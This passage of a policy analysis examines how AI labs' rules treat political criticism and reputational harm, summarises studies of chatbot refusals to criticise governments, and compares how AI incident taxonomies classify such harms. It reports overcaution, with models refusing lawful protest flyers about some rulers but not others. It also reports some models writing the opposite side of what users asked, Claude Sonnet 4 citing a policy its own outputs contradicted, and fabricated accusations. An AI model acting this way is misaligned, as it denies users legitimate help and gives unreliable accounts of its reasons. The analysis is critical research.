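Most of these policies name a kind of content but don't specify whose harm counts. A user can't tell from a ban on "harmful" activities whether it covers harm to a ministry's popularity. Anthropic's disinformation rule was the most detailed of the eight. It covered deceptive information about "a group, entity or person" and about the laws and procedures of institutions. The part on procedures addresses harm to how institutions function, such as harm from false voting instructions. The word "entity" could include a ministry, but the rule would allow the accurate summary in MINISTRY because it concerned only deceptive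 information.

Anthropic also banned "conspiratorial narratives" that target a specific group, individual or entity. This rule is riskier for users, because officials often dismiss corruption allegations as conspiracy theories, and a user who asks about such an allegation early on may have little evidence to the contrary.

Google allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms. That resembles a proportionality test, but users can't predict how Google will apply it.

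OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) is clearer about who might be harmed. It protects individuals against the disclosure of private information, groups defined by characteristics such as race or religion against hateful content, and authors and musicians against copying. One error it warns about is "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person", which describes MAYOR well.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the document, in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly on teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and the limits of what a model can do. Neither update's summary mentions political speech or privacy, so the October rules on those subjects probably still apply, though both updates included small changes that OpenAI didn't itemise. The guidance on false premises could help with questions like the one that led Gemma to accuse Senator Blackburn.

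Anthropic published its current constitution, *Claude's constitution*, on 21 January 2026. It applies to the company's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it. According to Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Claude should weigh values such as privacy, education and political freedom under the 84-page text. The constitution relies mostly on broad standards and judgment. This makes it adaptable to requests nobody foresaw, but users will find it hard to tell from reading it whether Claude will write a particular flyer.

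The two labs now differ in whether they invoke human rights. OpenAI calls human rights "paramount" to its mission and says its models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance. Anthropic's 2023 constitution cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which led Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues to count Anthropic among the companies committed to human rights law. Mor and colleagues report that the 2026 constitution doesn't contain the term "human rights". They regret the change because they see human rights law as a common language for a product used all over the world.

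| Lab | People and bodies its rules mention | Example of a vague rule | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Individuals, protected groups, creators | Ban on misinformation without a definition | "Paramount" in the Model Spec |
| Anthropic | Groups, persons, "entities", institutions' procedures | Open-ended list of protected traits | Cited in the 2023 constitution; term absent from the 2026 one |
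| Google | The public, in its exceptions clause | Ban on "harmful activities" | Separate corporate commitment |
| Meta | No closed list of protected groups | Ban on misinformation without a definition | Corporate policy of 2021 |
| xAI | People whom a user might mislead about an output's source | "Respect guardrails" | General commitment to free expression |

*Usage policies date from mid-2025, OpenAI's Model Spec from October 2025.*

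A lab can protect political freedom without using the phrase "human rights", and using it doesn't prevent the lab from training a model that refuses to criticise a king. But citing the human rights standard gives outsiders something to hold the lab to, including the standard's closed list of legitimate aims for restricting speech.

### Politicians, governments and local law

OpenAI's treatment of public figures mostly fits that list. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's telephone number, the model should give her office number. If the user then asks for her personal mobile number, the model should decline. The mayor has a right to privacy, but it doesn't extend to avoiding contact about her work.

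OpenAI also tells its models not to be gratuitously abusive towards individuals. This is a default, so a user who asks for a harsh joke about someone can have one unless the joke breaks another rule, such as the ban on attacking people for their race or religion. The default gives a king no more protection than it gives the computer science professor in OpenAI's own example, who asks the model to mock his hairline.

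OpenAI tells the model to refuse only when a rule or a higher-ranking instruction requires it, and not to avoid topics in ways that could "shut out some viewpoints from public life". By that standard, the model should write the flyer in FLYER.

In a contrasting example from OpenAI, a user asks for social media posts that will stir anti-government feeling among 18- to 25-year-olds in Britain by emphasising their economic worries. OpenAI wants the model to refuse because the posts are meant to influence the political views of a specific demographic group. The model should instead offer posts about personal finance and the British economy for a broad audience.

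The rule has a reasonable purpose, since a campaign could use a model to write thousands of messages that each exploit a particular group's fears. It protects the people who would receive the posts, not the government. But the example is too restrictive. Students who write to other students about rent and wages are doing ordinary politics, and the proposed alternative removes the criticism of the government along with the targeting. A less restrictive reply would keep the criticism and address it to everyone. OpenAI takes that approach in a nearby example. A user wants a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and the model offers a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at him personally.

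The Oversight Board notes that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell users not to break local laws. That instruction should make no difference in FLYER, but it becomes harmful if a model applies the law against insulting the king to every text about him.

For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes to its models' behaviour, including changes that local laws require, especially when they could affect fundamental human rights. It encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it, so someone who uses a model through a bank or a telecoms company might never learn why the model refused a request. OpenAI also forbids its models to adopt law enforcement as a goal of their own. That rule is meant to prevent whistleblowing and vigilantism, but a model that applied a foreign insult law to a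 user in Brisbane would be doing something similar.

### The lab's own reputation as a harm

OpenAI begins the Model Spec with three goals: to empower users and developers, to prevent serious harm, and to protect its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. It admits these goals can conflict. OpenAI forbids the model to pursue revenue for the company, but tells it to consider the likely preferences of several parties, including OpenAI, when an instruction is ambiguous. A model trained on this text might learn to avoid answers that would embarrass the company.

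Mor and colleagues describe Anthropic's constitution as giving the company's own interests general precedence over those of users. It matters which interests this broad description covers, because avoiding liability for a bomb recipe is very different from avoiding a critical newspaper article. The constitution also contains seven absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Anthropic justifies these prohibitions partly by the damage such acts could do to "trust in Claude or Anthropic".

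A company can legitimately aim to protect its reputation, but when a model writes a rude flyer for a user, nobody has made a false statement about the lab. If a newspaper accurately reports that ChatGPT wrote the flyer and some readers think less of OpenAI, the company is worse off, but nobody has wronged it. OpenAI's complaint would resemble the ministry's in MINISTRY.

A lab could reply that a bad reputation is often a sign of real harm. People were right to think less of Google after Gemma invented a rape accusation against a senator. But the senator's interest is enough to justify a correction, without counting Google's interest in its reputation. If a lab is worried about a fine, it can examine the law behind the fine as it would any other government demand.

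Worse, treating the lab's reputation as an independent reason to refuse favours whoever can embarrass the company most. A ministry has a press office and may be a large customer, while a private person in Norway has neither advantage. A claim that fails when the ministry makes it directly could then succeed because the lab fears the publicity. Labs can avoid this by requiring anyone who proposes a new restriction to name a claimant other than the lab.

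The one fairly harmless exception is the model's own political opinion, which readers may take as the company's position.

### How eight models handled controversial opinions

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a "formal framework for model behavior", but the company acknowledged in the Spec's October 2025 version that its models didn't yet fully follow it. Finding out how the models actually respond to users therefore requires testing them.

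Between 26 August and 10 September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave eight models the same 64 requests about lawful but contested opinions. Of these, 24 were for the arguments behind a position and 40 were for a Facebook post promoting one. Subjects included reparations for slavery, transgender athletes, the war in Ukraine and whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. The researchers counted it as a refusal if a model argued against the position it had been asked to support, but not if it wrote what the user wanted and added counterarguments.

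They also scored each company out of 66 points, using 27 questions. The test counted for 16 points and the usage policies for another 16. The rest covered areas such as openness about training, explanations to users and support for many languages.

| Model | Arguments written | Posts written | All requests | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
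| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 58% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | 58% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | 22% |

The American and French models explained every position but were often less likely to write a post supporting it. In Article 19's terms, they protected the user's right to receive ideas better than the right to impart them. Only the two Chinese models refused to set out arguments, and all of those refusals were on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs.

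Refusals had fallen since the think tank's smaller test in February 2024, when Claude answered 36% of requests, Gemini 46% and OpenAI's model 71%. Claude wrote none of the Facebook posts in that test. The later test used completely different models and a larger set of requests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but for Claude and Gemini it is too large to dismiss.

The overall ranking is less informative than the test. xAI got 11 of the 16 points for usage policies, and no other company got more than seven, although xAI had no hate speech or disinformation rules to assess. Without the policy points, GPT-5 would have come first with about 72% of the remaining points, followed by Llama 4, Gemini and Grok. A company with no written rule restricts less speech on paper, but xAI still removed posts after Grok's insults in July 2025, and users couldn't have known from its policies which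 posts it would remove.

In a companion chapter to the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University tested models for evasion. They had models turn news headlines into opinion questions, then asked for answers and social media posts on both sides of each question. No model refused a request outright. But when asked for posts answering "no", both GPT and DeepSeek wrote posts answering "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for posts answering "yes", GPT wrote posts answering "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek did so 13% of the time.

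Some of these switches may be misunderstandings, since a question like "Should the government stop banning protests?" is easy to answer the wrong way round. Greene and Shapiro used GPT-4o to judge which side each post took. But the pattern varied by subject. GPT often failed to write posts arguing against free speech principles, and DeepSeek resisted writing posts claiming that China destabilises the Middle East. A study that counted only refusals would have recorded no failures for either model.

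### Flyers and poems about ten governments

The Oversight Board published a larger test in July 2026, on criticism of governments. In March it had queried ten models from six companies about ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

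For each place, the Board chose four targets: a high office, a named leader, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. It then made seven requests about each.

- Two asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical poem.
- Three asked for a yes or no opinion: whether the target was doing a good job, whether there were good reasons to support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it.
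- Two involved violence: a theoretical justification for violence against the target, and a satirical poem depicting or endorsing it.

The Board made each request five times, for a total of 14,000. Technical failures removed 476, leaving 13,524 responses. Researchers labelled a sample by hand and used it to build automatic classifiers, which later agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. The researchers counted some evasive replies as refusals, such as a satirical poem with no criticism in it.

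On average, the models refused to write 14% of the flyers and poems about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, but the rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
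| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten models | 14% | 34% |

These rows leave out two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini. Since each model received about the same number of requests, the averages imply that these two together refused roughly 45% of requests about permissive places and 65% of those about restrictive ones. So they account for well over half of all refusals to criticise permissive governments.

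GPT-5.2 treated the two groups of countries almost equally, but it refused nearly a quarter of the requests for flyers. Equal treatment does little to help a user who is refused a flyer whichever government it is about. A model can write all of the flyers, as Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast did.

Most models refused to write flyers more often than poems. Claude Opus 4 refused one request to criticise the Chinese government on the grounds that the material was for use in protests and could "escalate tension". Flyers are more closely connected to public action than poems are, but that is no reason to refuse them, because peaceful protest is an exercise of the right to assemble.

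Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It refused all five against King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia and Xi Jinping. Its refusal to criticise President Erdoğan cited a policy that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but the Trump flyers show that it followed no such policy. A user who asked only about Erdoğan could not have known this.

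Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It has strong protection for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. The effect was largest in the two Claude models, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five flyers against President Lai Ching-te. An insult law can't explain this, but these models may have learned to treat any subject connected with China as sensitive. If so, a Taiwanese voter who wants to criticise an elected president is refused help because of a dispute with another government.

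The legal setting made no significant difference to refusals of the other requests. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both legally permissive and legally restrictive places. They refused 94% of requests for violent content about permissive places and 92% about restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast was an exception, refusing 61% for permissive places and 89% for restrictive ones.

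Gemini 3 Flash rarely gave its own opinion of a government, although it wrote every flyer and poem. A lab that worries about appearing biased can therefore keep its model from giving political opinions while still letting it help users express theirs.

When models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, but also more likely to advise that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Their judgments of the governments' performance did not differ significantly. Both DeepSeek models answered every question about protesting against Chinese authorities in the authorities' favour. Llama 4 Maverick showed both tendencies. It never recommended supporting a restrictive government, usually because of human rights abuses, but it often found no good reason to protest against one.

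### Limits and possible causes

The Board used only English, and only two of its seven requests asked for criticism. It tested the underlying models through cloud services, with the providers' optional safety filters switched off, so the results don't directly describe ChatGPT or the Gemini app. The apps may behave similarly, though, because Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found no significant difference when they repeated 12 of their own requests in each company's chat interface.

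The models are also outdated. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol a week before the Board published its study. Both Claude models date from May 2025, so they were older than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic trained them before it wrote its 2026 constitution. The results are a poor basis for ranking the companies today, but better evidence that a widely used model can have this problem without its users noticing.

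The language of a question could make the problem worse. In another study, published in *Nature* in May 2026 and reported by the Associated Press, researchers at American universities asked chatbots the same questions in several languages. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered in English that it isn't generally considered one, but in Chinese that it depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers concluded that text influenced by governments can affect American models through their training data, but found no evidence that governments had tried to influence the chatbots.

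The Board couldn't determine why the models it tested behaved as they did. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member, thinks many of the effects could come from poor checking by the companies rather than deliberate censorship (Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*). The Gemini results support this. If Google had a firm policy of protecting foreign rulers, Gemini 3 Flash would presumably have followed it too. Gemini 3 Pro wrote two of five flyers against Xi, which looks more like a vague tendency than a rule.

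National laws also don't fully explain the refusals. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote all five flyers against Erdoğan. Both refused most or all of the flyers against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. News reports about Thailand may mention its insult law so often that a model learns to associate criticism of the king with crime. In later training, labs reward models for avoiding illegal or risky content, which could turn that association into a refusal.

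Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no role in the research, and the Board analysed Meta's model the same way as the others. By the day the study came out, the Associated Press had asked several AI companies for their responses. Before the study, Anthropic had said that it trains Claude to be "politically even-handed", a goal that is hard to reconcile with Claude Sonnet 4's treatment of Trump and Xi. Meta reported in April 2025 that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for an earlier version. Llama 4 also wrote 95% of what Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues asked for. Nobody would have expected from either figure that it would refuse every request for a flyer against the King of Thailand, so a lab that tests only the controversies it already knows about can completely miss refusals like these.

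Under the Guiding Principles, companies should look for harm of this kind whether or not they intended it. The Board recommends that labs check for it at every stage, from choosing training data to deployment, and publish how they respond to government requests. It also wants users to receive a clear notice when a legal restriction has influenced an answer. To be reliable, that notice has to come from the lab's record of the restrictions it has applied, because a model can confidently give an explanation that has nothing to do with the real cause. If the refusal came from an accidental association in the training data, there is no law to cite, and the lab should correct the model.

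### Whether refusal protects users from prosecution

The best defence of these refusals is that they protect the user. A student in Bangkok who hands out a flyer against the king could go to prison, and a lab might not want its model to contribute to that. Many of the models' answers fit this concern. Of 232 answers advising that there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, 133 (57%) mentioned "risk" in the accompanying reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for permissive governments.

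The defence partly holds even though the Board sent its requests from Australia, where the flyer is legal. A model used through a cloud service normally receives only the text of a request, so it may have had no information about where the user was. Even a user in Brisbane could be a Thai citizen who plans to fly home or has parents in Bangkok. The danger is sometimes real, and a model should take it into account.

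Refusing is still a poor way to protect the student, who can write the flyer by hand or with Grok and face the same law. If the lab stores conversations, the refused request can still reach the police, so keeping less data would protect dissidents better than refusing.

A warning is less restrictive than a refusal and probably more useful. The model could write the flyer and add that Thailand imprisons people for insulting the monarchy, which could affect the user or relatives there. A student who didn't know about the law could then decide whether to take the risk, and one who already knew would lose nothing. Mill's objection to restricting people for their own good is especially strong here, because people who protest against a dictatorship usually understand the risk much better than a model does.

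The risk to other people is a better reason for caution, but it only justifies leaving out details, such as the names of people organising a secret meeting in Bangkok.

Another problem with the defence is that if the danger of punishment justified refusing to help, a government could make foreign AI models refuse more requests by punishing its critics more severely. A king who jailed critics for 15 years would be better protected than one who fined them. The insult law would then restrict speech in Australia, where no parliament has passed it, through concern for the people it threatens.

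The defence that refusals protect users from prosecution also doesn't match what the models did. Gemini 3 Pro wrote every flyer against Erdoğan, whose critics risk prosecution, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused most flyers against Taiwan's president, whose critics face no comparable danger.

The Board asked whether there were good reasons to protest against the Saudi government and required a yes or no, which left little room for a careful answer. But the danger of arrest isn't evidence that a protest lacks good reasons. If a real user asked the same question, a model could give people's reasons for protesting and then describe what has happened to those who did.

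## How incident taxonomies count harm to reputations and institutions

Public databases of AI incidents can alert labs to problems that their own tests didn't look for, and policymakers use them to decide what to regulate. Each database needs an incident taxonomy, a scheme for deciding what counts as an AI incident and for sorting incidents by type of harm and by who was harmed. If a taxonomy has a category for damage to a minister's reputation but none for a model's refusal to answer a voter's question, a lab can lower its incident count by having its models refuse more questions about ministers.

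### From a news report to a recorded incident

Most incidents are recorded in roughly the same way. Someone submits a report, or software finds news articles about an event. An editor or a language model decides whether the event meets the definition of an incident, then records the type of harm, the person or institution harmed and, in some schemes, the severity.

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, maintains the AI Incident Database, which held more than 540 incidents by June 2023. Anyone can nominate a published report for inclusion. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) note in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* that over 99% of the database's reports were in English and that it probably overrepresents newsworthy harms. It is therefore more likely to include a president's complaint about a chatbot than a model's refusal to write a student's flyer, which the student probably told nobody about.

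The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies articles grouped by event. Two OpenAI models decide whether each event is an incident, a hazard or neither. A third model uses three of the articles to write a summary and add details such as the harm type, severity and affected stakeholders.

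The OECD doesn't check whether the articles are accurate. It generates the harm type when an event enters the monitor and adds later articles for only four days. If a ministry complains that a chatbot has defamed it, and an auditor confirms what the chatbot wrote a month later, the entry could still contain the ministry's version. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would help in some cases.

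Language models also rate severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores each incident in the AI Incident Database for 13 types of harm, on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that uses Claude Sonnet to identify the harms in an incident and then, in a separate step, rate their severity. MIT reports that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. Experts often disagree about reputational harm, so this result is less reassuring for reputational harm than for physical injuries.

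Classifiers may also share the biases of the models they monitor. In the Oversight Board's tests, several models refused to criticise some rulers but not others. A model with that tendency might also rate an insult to a king as more harmful than the same insult to an elected president. Researchers could check for this by giving a classifier pairs of news stories that differ only in which leader a chatbot insulted.

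### The OECD's definitions and reporting form

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm:

- (a) harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws meant to protect fundamental rights, workers' rights or intellectual property;
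- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the environment.

An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms is an AI hazard.

Perset and Aranda put damage to an individual's reputation under (c), as a breach of fundamental rights, and damage to an organisation's reputation under (d), as a kind of harm to property. This fits the European judgments that treat a person's good name as a matter of dignity and a company's as a commercial asset. ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen would fall under (c), and Wolf River Electric's cancelled contracts under (d).

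A ministry is also an organisation. An annex to the definitions links reputational harm to "public trust" in an organisation, which a ministry can lose even though it has no customers. For individuals, (c) excludes most justified criticism, because an accurate report of a real conviction doesn't usually violate anyone's rights. For organisations, (d) doesn't require any wrong. The definitions therefore make it easier to record justified criticism as harm when it is about an organisation than when it is about a person, although human rights law gives public bodies less protection than people.

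The OECD definitions cover harm to an institution's ability to function better than harm to its reputation. False voting instructions can fall under (b) where a country treats elections as critical infrastructure, and elsewhere they can count as harm to communities under (d). Neither classification depends on what voters think of the electoral commission.

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) proposed a standard form for reporting incidents. They collected 88 criteria from four existing resources and chose 29, of which seven are mandatory. They kept "reputational" as a harm type but dropped the distinction between individuals and organisations. Submitters must choose a harm type but don't have to name the affected stakeholders, so they can complete a report of reputational harm without identifying whose reputation suffered.

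Submitters who do name a stakeholder can choose from consumers, children, workers, trade unions, business, government, civil society, the general public and "other". No option fits the mayor well. If the submitter picks "government", harm to a person falsely said to have a conviction is recorded as harm to an institution's reputation, under the same label the king and the ministry would get.

The form requires submitters to describe their role and their relation to the incident, and representing a government is one of the options. Readers can therefore recognise a ministry's complaint if the ministry files it, but not if a sympathetic newspaper or campaign group files it instead.

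Another field records the actions a company has taken, such as "mitigation" or "ceasing". If a lab responded to the ministry by blocking all questions about the ministry's budget, the database could list the block as mitigation of a harm, even though the block harmed users.

### CSET's four elements

Hoffmann and Frase developed their framework at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They recognise an AI harm only if four elements are present: an entity, a harm or potential harm to that entity, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that wouldn't have happened if the AI had been absent or had behaved differently. Companies and government agencies can both be harmed entities.

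The framework separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which observers can't see directly. The annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call that an inconvenience, while others might think it distressed the referee or the fans. Hoffmann and Frase observe that countries' ideas of harm from libel differ so much that claimants often shop around for the best place to sue.

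The version of the harm framework built for the AI Incident Database leaves out reputational harm, which the general framework lists as a possible intangible category. The database version tracks three intangible harms: detrimental content such as misinformation and hate speech, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights or democratic norms. A tangible harm must affect a specific and potentially identifiable entity. For an intangible harm, annotators only need to be able to describe the affected group, for example by race.

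Reputational harm can still count in this version if it costs money. The annotators treat being unable to keep, have or get something monetary as a financial loss, so Wolf River's lost $150,000 contract would qualify. Read literally, the rule could also cover a ministry whose budget parliament cut after a chatbot publicised its waste. The database would then record successful democratic oversight as a tangible harm. The causal test makes this less likely, since members of parliament could have read the published evidence without a chatbot.

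CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. The results show how much the definition of harm can change the count. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 82 of these incidents were in the information and communication sector, but only 59 met CSET's definition of AI harm.

### AIAAIC's longer list

AIAAIC is an independent, volunteer-run repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 1,500 of its cases to define nine types of harm and 69 specific harms. Abercrombie and colleagues also compared their taxonomy with eight others. Four of these nine taxonomies, including theirs, cover reputational harm, and seven cover human rights and civil liberties.

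AIAAIC's reputational type covers damage to any "individual, group or organisation", which, as written, includes a ministry. The specific harms are defined more narrowly. Defamation requires "false perception(s)", and loss of confidence or trust requires a "misleading or unfair" change in how others see someone. An accurate summary of a ministry's spending creates no false perception and doesn't mislead, but the ministry could still call it unfair, perhaps because the model didn't mention waste in other ministries.

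Damage to political institutions is a separate type of harm, which includes "institutional trust loss". Abercrombie and colleagues define this as an erosion of trust and weakened checks and balances, and list disinformation and influence operations among the possible causes. The definition seems to exclude accurate criticism, because such criticism is itself a check on government, but an annotator who read only the label might miss this.

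Other definitions could cover the protest flyer. "Dignity loss" includes disrespect for an individual, although the definition adds consequences, such as public stigmatisation, that a king is unlikely to suffer. "Societal destabilisation" includes strikes and demonstrations, with lost jobs and disinformation among the listed causes. A protest that a chatbot helped organise could therefore count as a harm to society, although the taxonomy also counts restrictions on freedom of assembly as a harm.

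AIAAIC describes harm to users' speech in more detail than the OECD and CSET do. It has separate entries for lost freedom of expression, lost access to information held by public bodies, and a "chilling effect" in which people such as journalists and judges censor themselves. A volunteer can therefore give a wrongful refusal a precise label instead of filing it under a general category for rights.

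### Serious incidents and the status of the victim

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more strictly. The text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, which Perset and Aranda quote, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't mention reputation, but a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime might still qualify if it breached a duty that protects fundamental rights, such as the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate.

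The ministry's lost popularity doesn't fit any of these headings, but neither do most refusals. The OECD's category (c) includes human rights violations in general, whereas the EU text requires a breach of an obligation under EU law. It isn't clear that any EU law obliges an AI lab to write a lawful flyer.

The UN human rights office's taxonomy sorts the risks of generative AI by the human rights they threaten, including freedom of expression. A ministry has no human rights, so it would have to show that its complaint concerned the rights of particular people.

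*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) greatly expands the list of victims. Besides living people, it includes the dead, public institutions, nations, religious beliefs and "relational trust and legitimacy". Turkey could therefore use this taxonomy to name both Atatürk and religious values as victims of Grok's insults. General Comment 34, by contrast, allows states to protect believers but not their beliefs.

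Khan and Prithula argue that a victim's moral status affects how serious a harm is, and they describe how 11 ethical theories would weigh different victims. In their account, rights-based ethics prioritizes individuals and ethnic groups, while social contract theory prioritizes public institutions and democratic norms, because harming these undermines the agreed structure of society. A ministry could cite that reasoning, but so could a citizen, since under most social contract theories, institutions are accountable to the people they govern.

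The paper is right that the victim's identity matters, and most other schemes give little guidance on how much. But moral status is only part of what makes a complaint legitimate. An honest mayor and a corrupt one have the same moral status, but a report of bribery wrongs only the honest one. The taxonomy's 66 harms include defamation and lost social standing, but no entry is specifically for loss of expression or access to information.

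### How the schemes would code the three requests

The table applies the wording of the OECD, CSET and AIAAIC schemes to FLYER, MAYOR and MINISTRY. FLYER and MINISTRY each have two rows, because the target may complain if the model answers and the user may complain if it refuses. The CSET column uses the version for the AI Incident Database.

| Event | OECD | CSET | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYER: the model writes it and the king complains | (c), but only if an insult law counts as protecting fundamental rights | No tracked category | "Loss of confidence/trust" if the flyer is unfair; possibly "dignity loss" |
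| FLYER: the model refuses and the user complains | (c), if the refusal violates a human right | Harm to rights or democratic norms | Loss of freedom of expression |
| MAYOR: the model invents a conviction | (c), reputational harm to an individual | Detrimental content | Defamation; information degradation |
| MINISTRY: the model gives an accurate summary and the ministry complains | (d), reputational harm to an organisation | No tracked category, unless the ministry loses money | None, unless an annotator considers the summary unfair |
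| MINISTRY: the model refuses and the user complains | (c), if the refusal violates a human right | Harm to rights or democratic norms | Loss of right to information, if a public body holds the evidence |

All three schemes would clearly record the false conviction. Whether they would record the king's complaint depends on whose view of rights the annotator accepts. Turkey defends its insult law as protecting dignity, so its officials could argue that an insult breaches a law "intended to protect fundamental" rights, in the OECD's words. The UN Human Rights Committee's position on lèse-majesté laws weakens that argument, but the OECD definition doesn't refer to the Committee's position. Perset and Aranda also allow each jurisdiction to decide how serious an incident is.

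### Whether justified criticism can count as harm

Even a scheme with careful definitions can record justified criticism as harm, because annotators rely on what other people have written. Under AIAAIC's rules, a harm is "actual" if news reports and other public sources explicitly state that it happened. If a newspaper printed a ministry's claim that a chatbot had damaged public trust, that could be enough to meet the condition. The distinction between actual and potential harm depends on whether the damage has happened, regardless of whether the criticism behind it was justified.

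*Grok AI Update Causes Offensive and Harmful Outputs on X Platform* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor, records that Grok directed vulgar and aggressive replies at people including politicians and public figures, and lists reputational harm as a result. The entry's text is AI-generated, and the monitor carries a notice that its information doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

Grok's behaviour that week deserved an entry, if only because it included praise of Hitler. The reputational label is less convincing, because a crude insult to a president makes no factual claim for readers to believe and so probably didn't change many people's opinion of him. The insult may well have offended him, but that is different from harming his reputation.

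A day after the date of that entry, an Ankara court blocked some of Grok's posts. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) treats the decision as censorship. A database could therefore describe the dispute as damage to a president's reputation, as a loss of expression for users in Turkey, or as both. An analyst who counted only reputational entries would miss the loss to users.

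### Whether a wrongful refusal can be recorded

The definitions do not exclude refusals. The OECD's form includes "failure to act" among the ways an AI system can be related to an incident. CSET's annotation fields in the AI Incident Database include a question about violations of human rights, civil liberties or democratic norms. Annotators could also record political bias as unequal treatment, although the published charts list ideology as the basis in only two incidents and race in 43.

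The word "violation" is a problem because the Covenant binds states, not labs. An annotator might reasonably decide that a private company that declines to write a flyer has violated nobody's rights. If a government ordered the refusal, the violation is easier to establish, but the government is then the main cause. The OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly" is wide enough to cover such a case, but the entry should still name the government.

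Another difficulty is that the Oversight Board sent its requests as a test, so no actual protester was denied a flyer. Under the OECD definitions, the results would be a hazard, because the same refusals could plausibly restrict a real user's speech.

A single refusal also looks trivial. A student who can't get a flyer from one model loses perhaps ten minutes, which any severity scale would rate as negligible. The damage comes from thousands of similar refusals on the same subject, and MIT acknowledges that its scale doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up across many events. The OECD definition is more flexible because it covers a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda accept that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

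The main obstacle to counting refusals is that somebody has to report them. A newspaper will cover a false murder accusation, but not a bland answer about a ministry's budget, which the user may not recognise as evasive. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's coverage into 14 themes and tracks attention to each over time. Such data are useful for studying what journalists write about, but a low number of reported refusals is very weak evidence of how often models refuse.

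### Possible remedies and their costs

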